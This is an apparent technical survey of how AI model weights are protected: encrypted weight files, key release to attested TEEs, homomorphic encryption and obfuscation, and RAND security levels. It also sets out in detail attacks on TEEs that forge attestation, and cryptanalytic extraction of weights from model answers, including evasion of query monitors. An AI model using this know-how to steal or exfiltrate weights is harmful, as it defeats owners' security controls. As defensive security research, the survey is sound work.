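Developers publish many models in Safetensors, a format in which a readable header lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), followed by the weights themselves. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption without changing this layout. It generates a separate key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, a mode that also detects tampering. It then encrypts these keys under one master key, stores them in the header and signs the header. Encrypting each tensor separately suits large models, because AES-GCM can encrypt at most 64 GiB in one message and a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB, about 30 times that limit.

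The header stays readable so that a program can load tensors individually, but this also lets anyone who copies the file learn much about the architecture. Encryption adds only 178 KB to Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. It increases the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter version from 10.5 to 24.4 seconds with the NumPy library. For a typical tensor, decryption took only about 14% of the loading time, and copying data took most of the rest.

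The header also contains rules about where the model may run. The loading program checks some of them on the user's machine, and a key broker, the server that hands out the master key, checks the others. A user who modifies the loading program can skip the local rules. The format stops a thief who has only the file, but after decrypting a tensor, the program keeps it in ordinary memory, where an administrator can read it. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and leave its protection to others.

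### Releasing the key to attested hardware

A model owner who doesn't trust the host's administrators can run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read. The processor encrypts whatever this area writes to memory, and the operating system never receives the keys. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the links between chips (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). In Nvidia's own benchmarks, inference in this mode ran at up to 98% of its normal speed (*Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*).

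The owner must also be able to tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. For this purpose the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that belongs to the chip. This is attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how it governs the release of the key (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular):

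1. The TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a signed document that contains its measurement and the public key.
2. It sends the document to the owner's key service.
3. The service verifies the signature and looks for the measurement on its list of approved software.
4. If both are in order, the service encrypts the weights' key under the public key and sends it back. Only the TEE has the private key that opens it.

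The owner also has to decide where the key service runs. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the service's policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on their own machine has to secure it and check attestation documents correctly, which is hard to engineer. The strictest option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. RAND's 2024 report effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are meant to withstand state attackers.

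A correct measurement identifies the running software, but that software may still leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the running program was compiled from it. They also warn that an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw if the key service still accepts its measurement.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, for model owners whose customers insist on running models on their own machines. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest lists the accepted measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker sends a single-use challenge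 so that nobody can reuse old evidence. The TEE must renew its authorisation regularly, and if it fails to, it must stop serving and erase the key.

According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers. The public test suite covers 91 cases, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so it tests the logic but not any particular machine. More fundamentally, the broker can't distinguish a signing key still inside the chip from one that an attacker has extracted.

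An attacker who can't get the key today may store the encrypted file and wait. The attacker is unlikely to break AES itself, but if the key release relies on elliptic curves alone, a large quantum computer could recover the key from a recording of that exchange. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will still want the weights by then.

### Attacks on the hardware

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. TDX encrypts memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

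When the processor signs something, it draws a secret random number k and uses successive groups of k's bits to look up values in a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each table entry and matched later reads to those entries to learn k. They could then calculate the signing key from k and the signature with simple algebra. With that key they could sign documents for any machine, including one without a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting another computer's GPU attestation as their own. A key broker that received such documents would send the key for the weights to an ordinary server.

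The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a September attack that uses an interposer costing under $200 to stop selected writes from reaching memory. The processor later reads an old value, which still decrypts correctly. The makers of server TEEs gave up detecting such replays in order to cover large memories, although *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published a month earlier, lists this detection among the guarantees of a TEE.

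DDRop dropped memory writes to take over the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may use. The attack read a victim's memory and overwrote its launch measurement, so software of the attacker's choice could pass attestation. DDRop demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine.

Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses malicious motherboard firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it read protected memory and forged attestation on AMD's Zen 5 server chips every time. AMD has issued firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD's older Milan chips that extracts the seed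 from which a chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with the seed can sign as though the machine ran patched firmware. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

AMD and Intel leave it to their customers to defend against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE with protection against physical attacks, so these processors don't meet them.

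How serious this is depends on who owns the building. In a developer's own data centre, a TEE adds protection beyond guards and locked doors, though KU Leuven (2025) points out that maintenance staff could carry out a similar attack without leaving a trace. On a customer's premises, the setting the Weight Custody Manifest is designed for, the suspected thief can take their time opening the server.

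Ordinary attestation does not establish where a server is, so Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying its location or releasing keys only to individual processors known to be in secure places. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none of seven tested ways to bind attestation to a network connection stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. The Weight Custody Manifest encrypts the model key under a public key named in the attestation evidence, so a machine that only relays the evidence should be unable to decrypt the model key. This works only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE.

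### Disguising weights on an ordinary GPU

If the GPU has no confidential mode, the owner can keep a small TEE on the processor and give the GPU disguised weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The TEE picks a secret invertible matrix A, gives the GPU the product WA once, and sends A⁻¹x for each request. The GPU then computes

WA · A⁻¹x = Wx

without holding W. A second secret matrix can disguise the result. But models apply non-linear functions between these multiplications, and a mixed input generally gives the wrong result there. The data must keep returning to the TEE, and this traffic slows the model down.

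*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, passes disguised values through several consecutive layers before the TEE has to process them, which makes it up to 13.8 times faster than earlier schemes. It mixes the values using Householder matrices of the form I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. Each matrix is a reflection, so applying it twice restores the original values. To reduce computation, the TEE reflects small blocks separately, and random permutations spread the values across blocks.

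Wang and colleagues base their security claim on how thoroughly the scheme mixes the weights rather than on a problem such as LWE. Reflections and permutations don't change a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. Unless other steps alter these values, someone who suspects that W comes from a published model could check by comparing singular values.

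### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes the need to trust the host's hardware with any secret. The host adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and the holder of the secret key decrypts the result. For neural networks, researchers mostly use CKKS, a scheme that Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song published in 2017. Its results contain small errors, much like those of floating-point arithmetic.

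The first step, encoding, packs N/2 numbers into a polynomial with N whole-number coefficients, where xᴺ counts as −1 as in Ring-LWE. At N/2 chosen complex roots of xᴺ = −1, the polynomial takes the values of those numbers multiplied by a scale Δ. For N = 4, the expression x − x³ equals √2 at one chosen root and −√2 at the other. A polynomial A + B(x − x³) therefore stores the pair A + √2·B and A − √2·B. With Δ = 1,000, the weights 0.5 and −1.2 become

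−350 + 601(x − x³)

and decoding returns 0.49994 and −1.19994.

Multiplying two polynomials multiplies the stored numbers pairwise. The pair (2, 3) becomes 2,500 − 354(x − x³). Since (x − x³)² = 2, multiplying this polynomial by the first one gives −1,300,508 + 1,626,400(x − x³). The scale is now Δ², so the software divides by 1,000 and rounds, which is called rescaling. The decoded result is (0.9985, −3.6005), and the exact answer is (1, −3.6).

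To encrypt a polynomial m, the key holder draws a uniformly random polynomial a and a small error e, and gives the host the pair

c₀ = −a·s + m + e and c₁ = a, both modulo q

where the secret s is a polynomial with small coefficients. Anyone who knows s can compute c₀ + c₁s = m + e, which is nearly m. To everyone else c₀ looks random, provided Ring-LWE is hard. CKKS uses the rank-1 form of that problem, which is exposed in principle to the quantum algorithm of November 2026.

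The host adds ciphertexts part by part, and their errors add up. For a product it expands

(c₀ + c₁s)(c₀′ + c₁′s) = d₀ + d₁s + d₂s²

which leaves three parts instead of two. The key holder supplies an evaluation key, essentially an encryption of s² under s, that lets the host fold the third part into the other two. Publishing it requires an extra assumption called circular security: that encrypting a function of the key under the key itself does no harm. Nobody has derived this from Ring-LWE.

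Multiplication also enlarges the errors, because

(m + e)(m′ + e′) = mm′ + me′ + m′e + ee′

If the messages are near 2^40 and the errors near 2^10, the two middle terms add up to about 2^51. Rescaling by Δ = 2^40 reduces this to 2^11, so the calculation loses about one bit of precision. It also loses 40 bits of modulus, since rescaling divides q as well. The owner can't start with an enormous q, because that makes Ring-LWE easier to solve. At N = 32,768, a 2018 community standard allows a q of up to 881 bits for 128 bits of security. That is enough for at most 22 multiplications in a row, far fewer than a large language model needs.

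Bootstrapping restores the modulus without decrypting. Once the modulus has shrunk to q₀, the host treats the same ciphertext as if it had a large modulus. It would then decrypt to m + q₀I, where I is an unknown polynomial with small whole-number coefficients. To remove the multiple of q₀ using only addition and multiplication, the host evaluates a polynomial that approximates

(q₀/2π) · sin(2πt/q₀)

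for each coefficient t. The sine repeats every q₀ and is almost a straight line near zero. For q₀ = 1,000 and t = 3,007, the formula gives 6.998 instead of 7. Bootstrapping itself consists of many multiplications, so systems that need it usually work with N = 65,536.

The model's own non-linear functions also have to be replaced with polynomials. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, by Park, Park and colleagues, replaces softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with a polynomial that uses eight levels of the modulus and assumes inputs between −96 and 0. A wider range requires polynomials that take more computation, and it also makes bootstrapping less precise. This is a problem for language models because they occasionally produce very large values.

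Park and colleagues therefore rotate the values to spread them out. One such rotation turns (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 9.7) into (4.95, −4.55, −4.85, 5.05), which nearly halves the largest absolute value. The next weight matrix includes the reverse rotation, so the model computes the same function.

### Whose data stays hidden

Work on private inference usually protects the user. The user encrypts the prompt, and the server computes on it with unencrypted weights. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) defines privacy to mean that only the client can read the prompt and the answer. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) starts from published weights and hides only the queries, by dividing the work between two servers that must not collude.

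Commercial TEE services also emphasize protecting customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the AI company Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see this data. But encrypting prompts does not stop a server from copying weights it holds in readable form.

To hide the weights from the host with FHE, the owner has to encrypt them too. Multiplying an encrypted value by a readable weight takes comparatively little computation and needs no evaluation key. If the weights are encrypted, each of these products multiplies two encrypted values, which takes more computation.

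Storage grows as well. With N = 32,768 and an 881-bit modulus, a 7.2 MB ciphertext holds 16,384 numbers, which would need 33 KB as ordinary 16-bit weights. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would grow from 16 GB to about 3.5 TB, although ciphertexts with a smaller starting modulus take less space.

Deciding who holds the secret key is also difficult, because ordinary CKKS can combine ciphertexts only if they use the same key. If the model owner holds it, the owner can read the user's prompt and must decrypt every answer, but if the user holds it, the user can decrypt the weights. Multi-key schemes let each party keep its own key, but both must take part in decryption, which adds overhead.

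### Speed in 2026

*SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 CKKS frameworks that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters from start to finish. Only 20% of the implementations it surveys both keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it. Encrypted inference is still about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* (Trivedi, 2026) puts the slowdown at roughly 100,000 times for a small text encoder on a GPU, and finds only trusted execution environments (TEEs) in production use.

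Park and colleagues report much more usable times of 15 seconds to the first token and one second for each later token, on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards. (Their title names Llama 2 7B, but one of their slides names Llama 3 8B.) A 300-token answer would take a little over five minutes. They compare their system with a rival that needed 134 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on eight B200s, Nvidia's much more expensive data-centre chips.

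These times cover only 128 encrypted tokens. The server first processes the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents unencrypted, because Park and colleagues consider it impractical to encrypt everything. Their system also multiplies encrypted data by readable weights, so the 15 seconds don't indicate how long a model with hidden weights would take.

### How a decrypted answer can reveal the key

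CKKS carries another risk when the key holder shares results. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value can often calculate the secret key. The decrypted polynomial is m′ = c₀ + c₁s, so

s = (m′ − c₀)/c₁ modulo q

whenever c₁ has an inverse. Ring-LWE is hard because the attacker doesn't know the error, but m′ contains the error in its last digits. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from several widely used software libraries in this way. They did not contradict the original security proof, whose definition gives the attacker no decrypted results.

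A user who encrypts a prompt and keeps the decrypted answer private is safe from this attack, but an owner who encrypts the weights is vulnerable because the owner decrypts answers for other people. A dishonest host could open a customer account, compare the answers with the ciphertexts it computed, recover s and decrypt all the weights. The owner can prevent this by adding random noise much larger than e before releasing a result, although this makes the result less precise. Releasing only the chosen token instead of exact probabilities reveals much less, but requires its own security analysis.

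### Watermarks for encrypted data

The errors in homomorphic ciphertexts can carry a watermark. In *Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou and Zheng (2026) aim to let participants in a shared computation prove that their encrypted contribution went into it. They use a scheme in which decryption first computes m + p·e, where m is the message and e is the error, and then takes the remainder modulo p. With p = 16, m = 9 and e = 5, the intermediate value is 89. Adding 2p raises it to 121, but the remainder is still 9.

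ARWMark places a signal in the errors and detects it by correlation after the host has added ciphertexts. MRWMark builds the mark from solutions of linear equations and also survives multiplication, but it shows only whether a mark is present. Both methods must leave the decrypted message unchanged, so the mark disappears on decryption. The mark can trace encrypted weights through a computation but can't identify a stolen model once somebody has decrypted it.

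### Program obfuscation

With program obfuscation, the host would need no key. The owner would give out a scrambled program that produces the same outputs as the model but hides the weights. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can scramble every program so that the scrambled version reveals nothing beyond its outputs.

Researchers therefore aim for indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker can tell which one a scrambled version came from. For a model, this hides which of several equivalent sets of weights the owner used, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the weights are hard to recover.

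In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from four assumptions: the hardness of LWE, of a version of LPN modulo a large prime, and of a problem on elliptic curves, and the existence of a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator. They later removed the need for LWE. The proof requires the assumptions to hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problem.

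No one can run this construction on anything like a neural network. An older one that Daniel Apon and colleagues implemented in 2014 needed hours of computing and gigabytes of storage to scramble a function that only recognises one short number. Functional encryption, a related technique whose keys reveal only a chosen function of the hidden data, is also far from practical. Trivedi calculates that the keys for one attention layer would take up to four tebibytes.

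Even with an efficient obfuscator, a thief who stole the obfuscated model could still run it, so the owner would keep the weights secret but lose control over who uses the model.

### Cryptography among RAND's controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 routes of attack, to be introduced within six to 12 months. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which has 20 families ranging from staff screening to physical protection, and cryptography belongs mostly to one of these. Some of the most useful controls are simple, such as storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices.

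Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists attack routes from the 2024 report, including bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired and armed break-ins. Some of these would give the attacker the help of someone allowed to use the key. The table compares three kinds of encryption against a few attack routes, assuming the owner has kept no unencrypted copy of the weights.

| Route to the weights | Encrypted file | Key released only to an attested TEE | Weights encrypted with FHE |
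|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the stored file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reading memory as the host's administrator | Open | Blocked if the TEE has no exploitable flaw | Blocked |
| Attaching an interposer to the memory | Open | Open on current Intel and AMD servers | Blocked |
| Bribing someone who approves the serving software | Open | Open | Blocked unless that person can reach the key |
| Rebuilding the model from its answers | Open | Open | Open |

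FHE blocks the most routes, but nobody can yet run a large model with encrypted weights at a useful speed. The entries in its column depend on the owner keeping the key off the host and not publishing exact decrypted results.

Training produces the weights unencrypted, so readable copies often exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying these copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training inside a TEE from the start. For the most dangerous models, they consider denying even the owner direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop the most capable state attackers while keeping data centres productive and easy to update, which is harder when the developer's own staff can't open the weights file.

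## Recovering a model's weights from its answers

No form of encryption can stop customers from learning about the weights, because the model computes every answer from them. Suppose a service scores loan applications with a very simple model, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. It returns b for an application of all zeros, and wᵢ + b for one with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A customer can therefore recover the whole model with n + 1 queries.

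Encrypted inference has the same limit, because its security definitions only require hiding what the answer doesn't already reveal. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that researchers working on such protocols often assume answers reveal little, and shows that for a common type of network, the answers can reveal practically all the weights.

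### Why a network is easier to break than a cipher

Carlini and colleagues treat extraction as a chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker picks messages, sees their encrypted forms and tries to work out the key. In extraction, the weights take the place of the key. The comparison is close because a cipher such as AES and a simple neural network both alternate linear steps with simple non-linear ones.

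Cipher designers choose these steps to resist this attack. If one bit of the message changes, about half the bits of the ciphertext change after a few rounds, so an attacker learns very little by comparing similar messages. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights for accuracy, and nobody tests them for resistance to chosen inputs.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a number called the bias and applies an activation function. The attack concerns networks whose activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Such a network is exactly linear except where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can therefore change an input slightly and measure a slope, which is impossible with a well-designed cipher.

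### What one bend reveals

Take a neuron with two inputs that contributes

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 6)

to the output. The attacker knows the form of this expression but none of its numbers. They hold x₂ at 0 and slowly raise x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ = −2 and then climbs with slope 6. At that bend, the sum inside the neuron is exactly 0.

Next, the attacker measures how sharply the output bends at the point (−2, 0). For a small step δ in some direction e, they compute

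f(x + δe) + f(x − δe) − 2f(x)

which is 0 wherever the network is linear. Along x₁ the result is 6δ and along x₂ it is 8δ, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Raising and lowering both inputs together gives 2δ. If the weights had the same sign, it would give 14δ. The weights are therefore proportional to (3, −4), and because the sum vanishes at (−2, 0), the bias on this scale is 6.

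The scale itself remains unknown, but this doesn't matter. Doubling 3, −4 and 6 while halving the 2 in front gives the same function.

The overall sign of a neuron's weights and bias does matter, but the attacker can't determine it from the bend. In a full network the other neurons add their own slopes, so the attacker sees only the change in slope at the bend. A neuron with weights (3, −4) and bias 6 bends at the same place and by the same amount as one with weights (−3, 4) and bias −6, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, which is linear and adds no bend. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take up to 2^256 attempts.

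Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate what the second layer receives and repeat the procedure there. Carlini and colleagues extracted a handwritten-digit recognition network with 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 weights. They needed about three million queries, or 30 per weight, and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25.

They assumed that the attacker knows the sizes of the layers, can submit any list of real numbers and receives the output with 64-bit precision. They expected later work to relax most of these conditions, but considered ReLU (or another function made of straight pieces) essential, because smooth functions have no sharp bends. In 2024 Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs in polynomial time, and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million weights.

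### From full outputs to labels

A service can hide the numerical output and return only a label, such as "dog" or "car". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that several papers on extraction had called this a defence. In it, Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first attack that recovers weights from labels alone. The attack took exponential time, and they could run it only on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

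*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents a much faster method. The attacker can't see slopes, but can find a point where the label changes from "dog" to "car" by repeatedly halving the distance between a "dog" input and a "car" input. The boundary between the labels is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, which makes it bend. The attacker follows the boundary from bend to bend. Each bend lies on the surface where one neuron switches, and two bends from the same first-layer neuron are usually enough to reconstruct that surface, which gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

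To find the sign, the attacker starts at a bend and walks along the boundary in both directions. A neuron affects later layers only on the side where it is active, so the attacker usually reaches a bend caused by a later layer sooner on that side. This doesn't always happen, so Carlini and colleagues needed between 100 and 1,000 starting points per neuron.

Carlini's team reported extracting a network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights, trained to classify small photographs. However, Ito, Miura and Todo point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) that the program read the network's internal state to find the signs, which a real attacker can't do. Carlini's team later added a demonstration using only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights they had chosen to be orthogonal, which makes the signs much easier to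 find.

Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack on trained networks using only labels. They determined each neuron's sign from the bends already collected, without further queries, by comparing how much the angle between the boundary and the neuron's weights varies from bend to bend on each side. The angle varies more on the side where the neuron is active, because its weights help determine the boundary's direction there. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers, they gave the method exact data. With 50 bends per neuron, it found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the walking method found 337 from the same bends.

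The complete attack recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. It missed only neurons that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of test inputs, though these inputs were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothing.

The attack needed about 5 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At 1,000 queries per second, collecting the answers would take two months for a smaller network and more than three years for a larger one. Working out the weights' directions afterwards took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes.

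| Attack | Answers used | Largest network | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Full outputs | 100,480 weights, 1 hidden layer | About 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | Full outputs | About 1.25 million weights, 8 hidden layers | Demonstrated only for finding the signs |
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2024 | Labels | 4 hidden neurons | Exponential time |
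| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 935,370 weights, 4 hidden layers | Read internal state to find the signs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | About 14,000 weights, 6 hidden layers | About 106 billion queries |

Keeping the architecture secret offers less protection than it once seemed to. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the picture. The weights recovered for such a neuron are 0 outside its patch, so an attacker can infer the size of the patches and the distance between them from the pattern of zeros. Similar clues reveal the other design choices. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from full outputs and from labels, with few extra queries.

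### The dispute over running time

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, accept the logic of the 2024 attack but reject its assumption that a reasonable number of queries will reveal bends for every neuron. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer and measured how often each neuron switched on random inputs. Among the neurons that switched least often in each layer, the probability of switching fell exponentially with depth.

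The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on affects every answer and never produces a bend. If the attacker leaves it out, the weights calculated for later layers are wrong. Finding an input that switches it off can take exponentially many queries.

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around this problem, called cross-layer extraction. While a ReLU is on, it passes its input through unchanged, so the layers before and after it act as a single linear step. The method uses bends in the next layer to work out the combined weights. The copy matches the original except on the very rare inputs that switch the neuron off. They used the same idea in the 2026 attack for individual weights that they couldn't reach directly.

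The disagreement is therefore partly about the goal. Recovering every weight of a deep network separately may well take exponential time, while making a copy that agrees with it on almost all inputs may take far fewer queries. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons could escape their method, but thought this unlikely in normally trained networks. The evidence against this view comes from experiments on two small image collections, so it doesn't establish how often neurons escape in other networks.

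### When encrypted inference helps the attacker

Some private inference protocols make extraction easier than an ordinary service does. They use homomorphic encryption for the linear steps and a joint calculation between client and server for the non-linear ones. Before each joint calculation, the server hides an internal value y by subtracting a random number r, and the client receives y − r. If both parties follow the protocol, neither should learn anything.

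*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) considers a client that cheats by adding a number to its share of y, a neuron's value before ReLU. This changes y without the server noticing. The client starts with an input on the boundary between two labels, where almost any internal change alters the label. If y is −3, ReLU turns it into 0, and the label stays the same as long as the client adds less than 3. Above 3, the neuron becomes active and the label changes, so the client learns y. From enough such values, it can calculate the weights of each layer by solving linear equations.

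The client can intervene at every layer, so adding layers does not protect the model. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.7 million weights, Chen and Fan needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. Protocols that check whether the client follows the rules prevent the attack but require more computation and communication.

### What researchers recovered from production language models

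Commercial language models are harder to attack because their inputs are tokens, which can't be changed by a tiny amount, and because most of these models use smooth activation functions. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and a larger team still recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries.

The final layer multiplies a list h of d internal numbers by a matrix W, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. In ada, d is 1,024 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same 1,024 columns of W. An attacker who collects lists for many prompts finds that after 1,024 of them, each further list is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals d. The lists also reveal W up to multiplication by an unknown 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, because W and h can change together without changing any score.

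The services showed only the probabilities of the top few tokens, not the full list of scores, but they let users raise the score of any token. The team could therefore raise each token in turn into the top few and see its probability. OpenAI and Google restricted these functions after the team warned them, which made the attack harder. The attack never reached the layers before the last one, which hold most of a large model's weights.

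### Networks that are provably hard to learn

Some networks resist every efficient attack, under the standard assumption that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. A network can compute a pseudorandom function whose security follows from this assumption. The function's outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Anyone who could rebuild the network from its answers could predict its output on new inputs, and so could distinguish the function from real coin flips. Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka used this idea in 2022 to prove that ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers can be hard to learn even when the learner chooses the inputs.

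This doesn't help the owner of a useful model. The networks that are hard to recover output what looks like noise, whereas people pay for an image classifier because its answers follow a pattern. Attaching a pseudorandom component to the classifier would either spoil its answers or leave the useful part as easy to copy as before.

Other hardness theorems cover only attackers who receive random examples. Song, Zadik and Bruna proved in 2021 that if worst-case lattice problems are hard, even a single neuron that computes cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩) is hard to learn from random inputs when the outputs contain small errors. But an attacker who chooses the inputs can increase one input coordinate at a time and calculate the size of its weight from how fast the output oscillates.

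Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi showed in 2020, under an assumption about random logic formulas, that no efficient algorithm can learn most randomly weighted ReLU networks with one hidden layer from examples if it must work for every distribution of inputs. In 2023 Daniely and Elad Granot gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers such networks, under mild conditions, by querying them on chosen inputs, and it also works for many networks with two hidden layers. An owner can therefore rely on theorems about random examples only if the owner can stop attackers from choosing their inputs.

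### The limits of watching queries

An owner might try to prevent extraction by monitoring queries and refusing to serve anyone whose inputs look unusual. Ari Karchmer, who studied such defences in 2022, calls a monitor complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it prevents extraction. If a monitor could force everyone to submit inputs that look like random examples, one might hope to prove it sound by assuming that the model is hard to learn from such examples.

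Karchmer showed that this hope fails for models that a small decision tree can compute. No efficient monitor of queries to such models can be both complete and sound if LPN, the problem that some watermarks also rely on, is hard even for attackers with subexponential time. His proof builds on covert learning, which he and Ran Canetti introduced in 2021. Roughly speaking, the attacker disguises the chosen queries with LPN samples, which look uniformly random to the monitor. The attacker alone knows the secret behind the samples and uses it to extract the desired information from the answers.

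Monitoring can still be useful in practice, because the theorem concerns models much simpler than a language model and monitors that judge customers only by the inputs they send. An owner can also verify identities or limit the number of queries. With a limit of one million queries per account, the smallest label-only extraction by Ito and colleagues would take more than 5,000 accounts. Such limits have less effect on attacks that need fewer queries.

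### An NP-hardness theorem and what it leaves open

Owners can also restrict the answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes this for audits that check whether a model treats groups of people equally. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between the model's decisions. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, each response is −1, 0 or 1. Ajarra and Basu call the function that returns these responses a bias probe and state as a theorem that recovering the model from it is NP-hard.

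Their proof concerns the narrower problem of deciding whether at most B queries, chosen from a permitted list, can tell apart all the models on a list of candidates. A doctor faces the same problem when choosing the fewest tests that distinguish every pair of diseases. This problem is called minimum test cover and is NP-complete.

Suppose models A, B, C and D answer three permitted queries with 000, 100, 010 and 111, respectively. The first two queries are enough to distinguish all four models. Finding a smaller set of queries like this can be very hard when there are many models and queries, but a thief doesn't need one. In the instances that the proof constructs, every pair of candidates differs on at least one permitted query, so asking all the queries identifies the model. With 1,000 candidates and 200 permitted queries, for example, the thief can identify the model by asking all 200.

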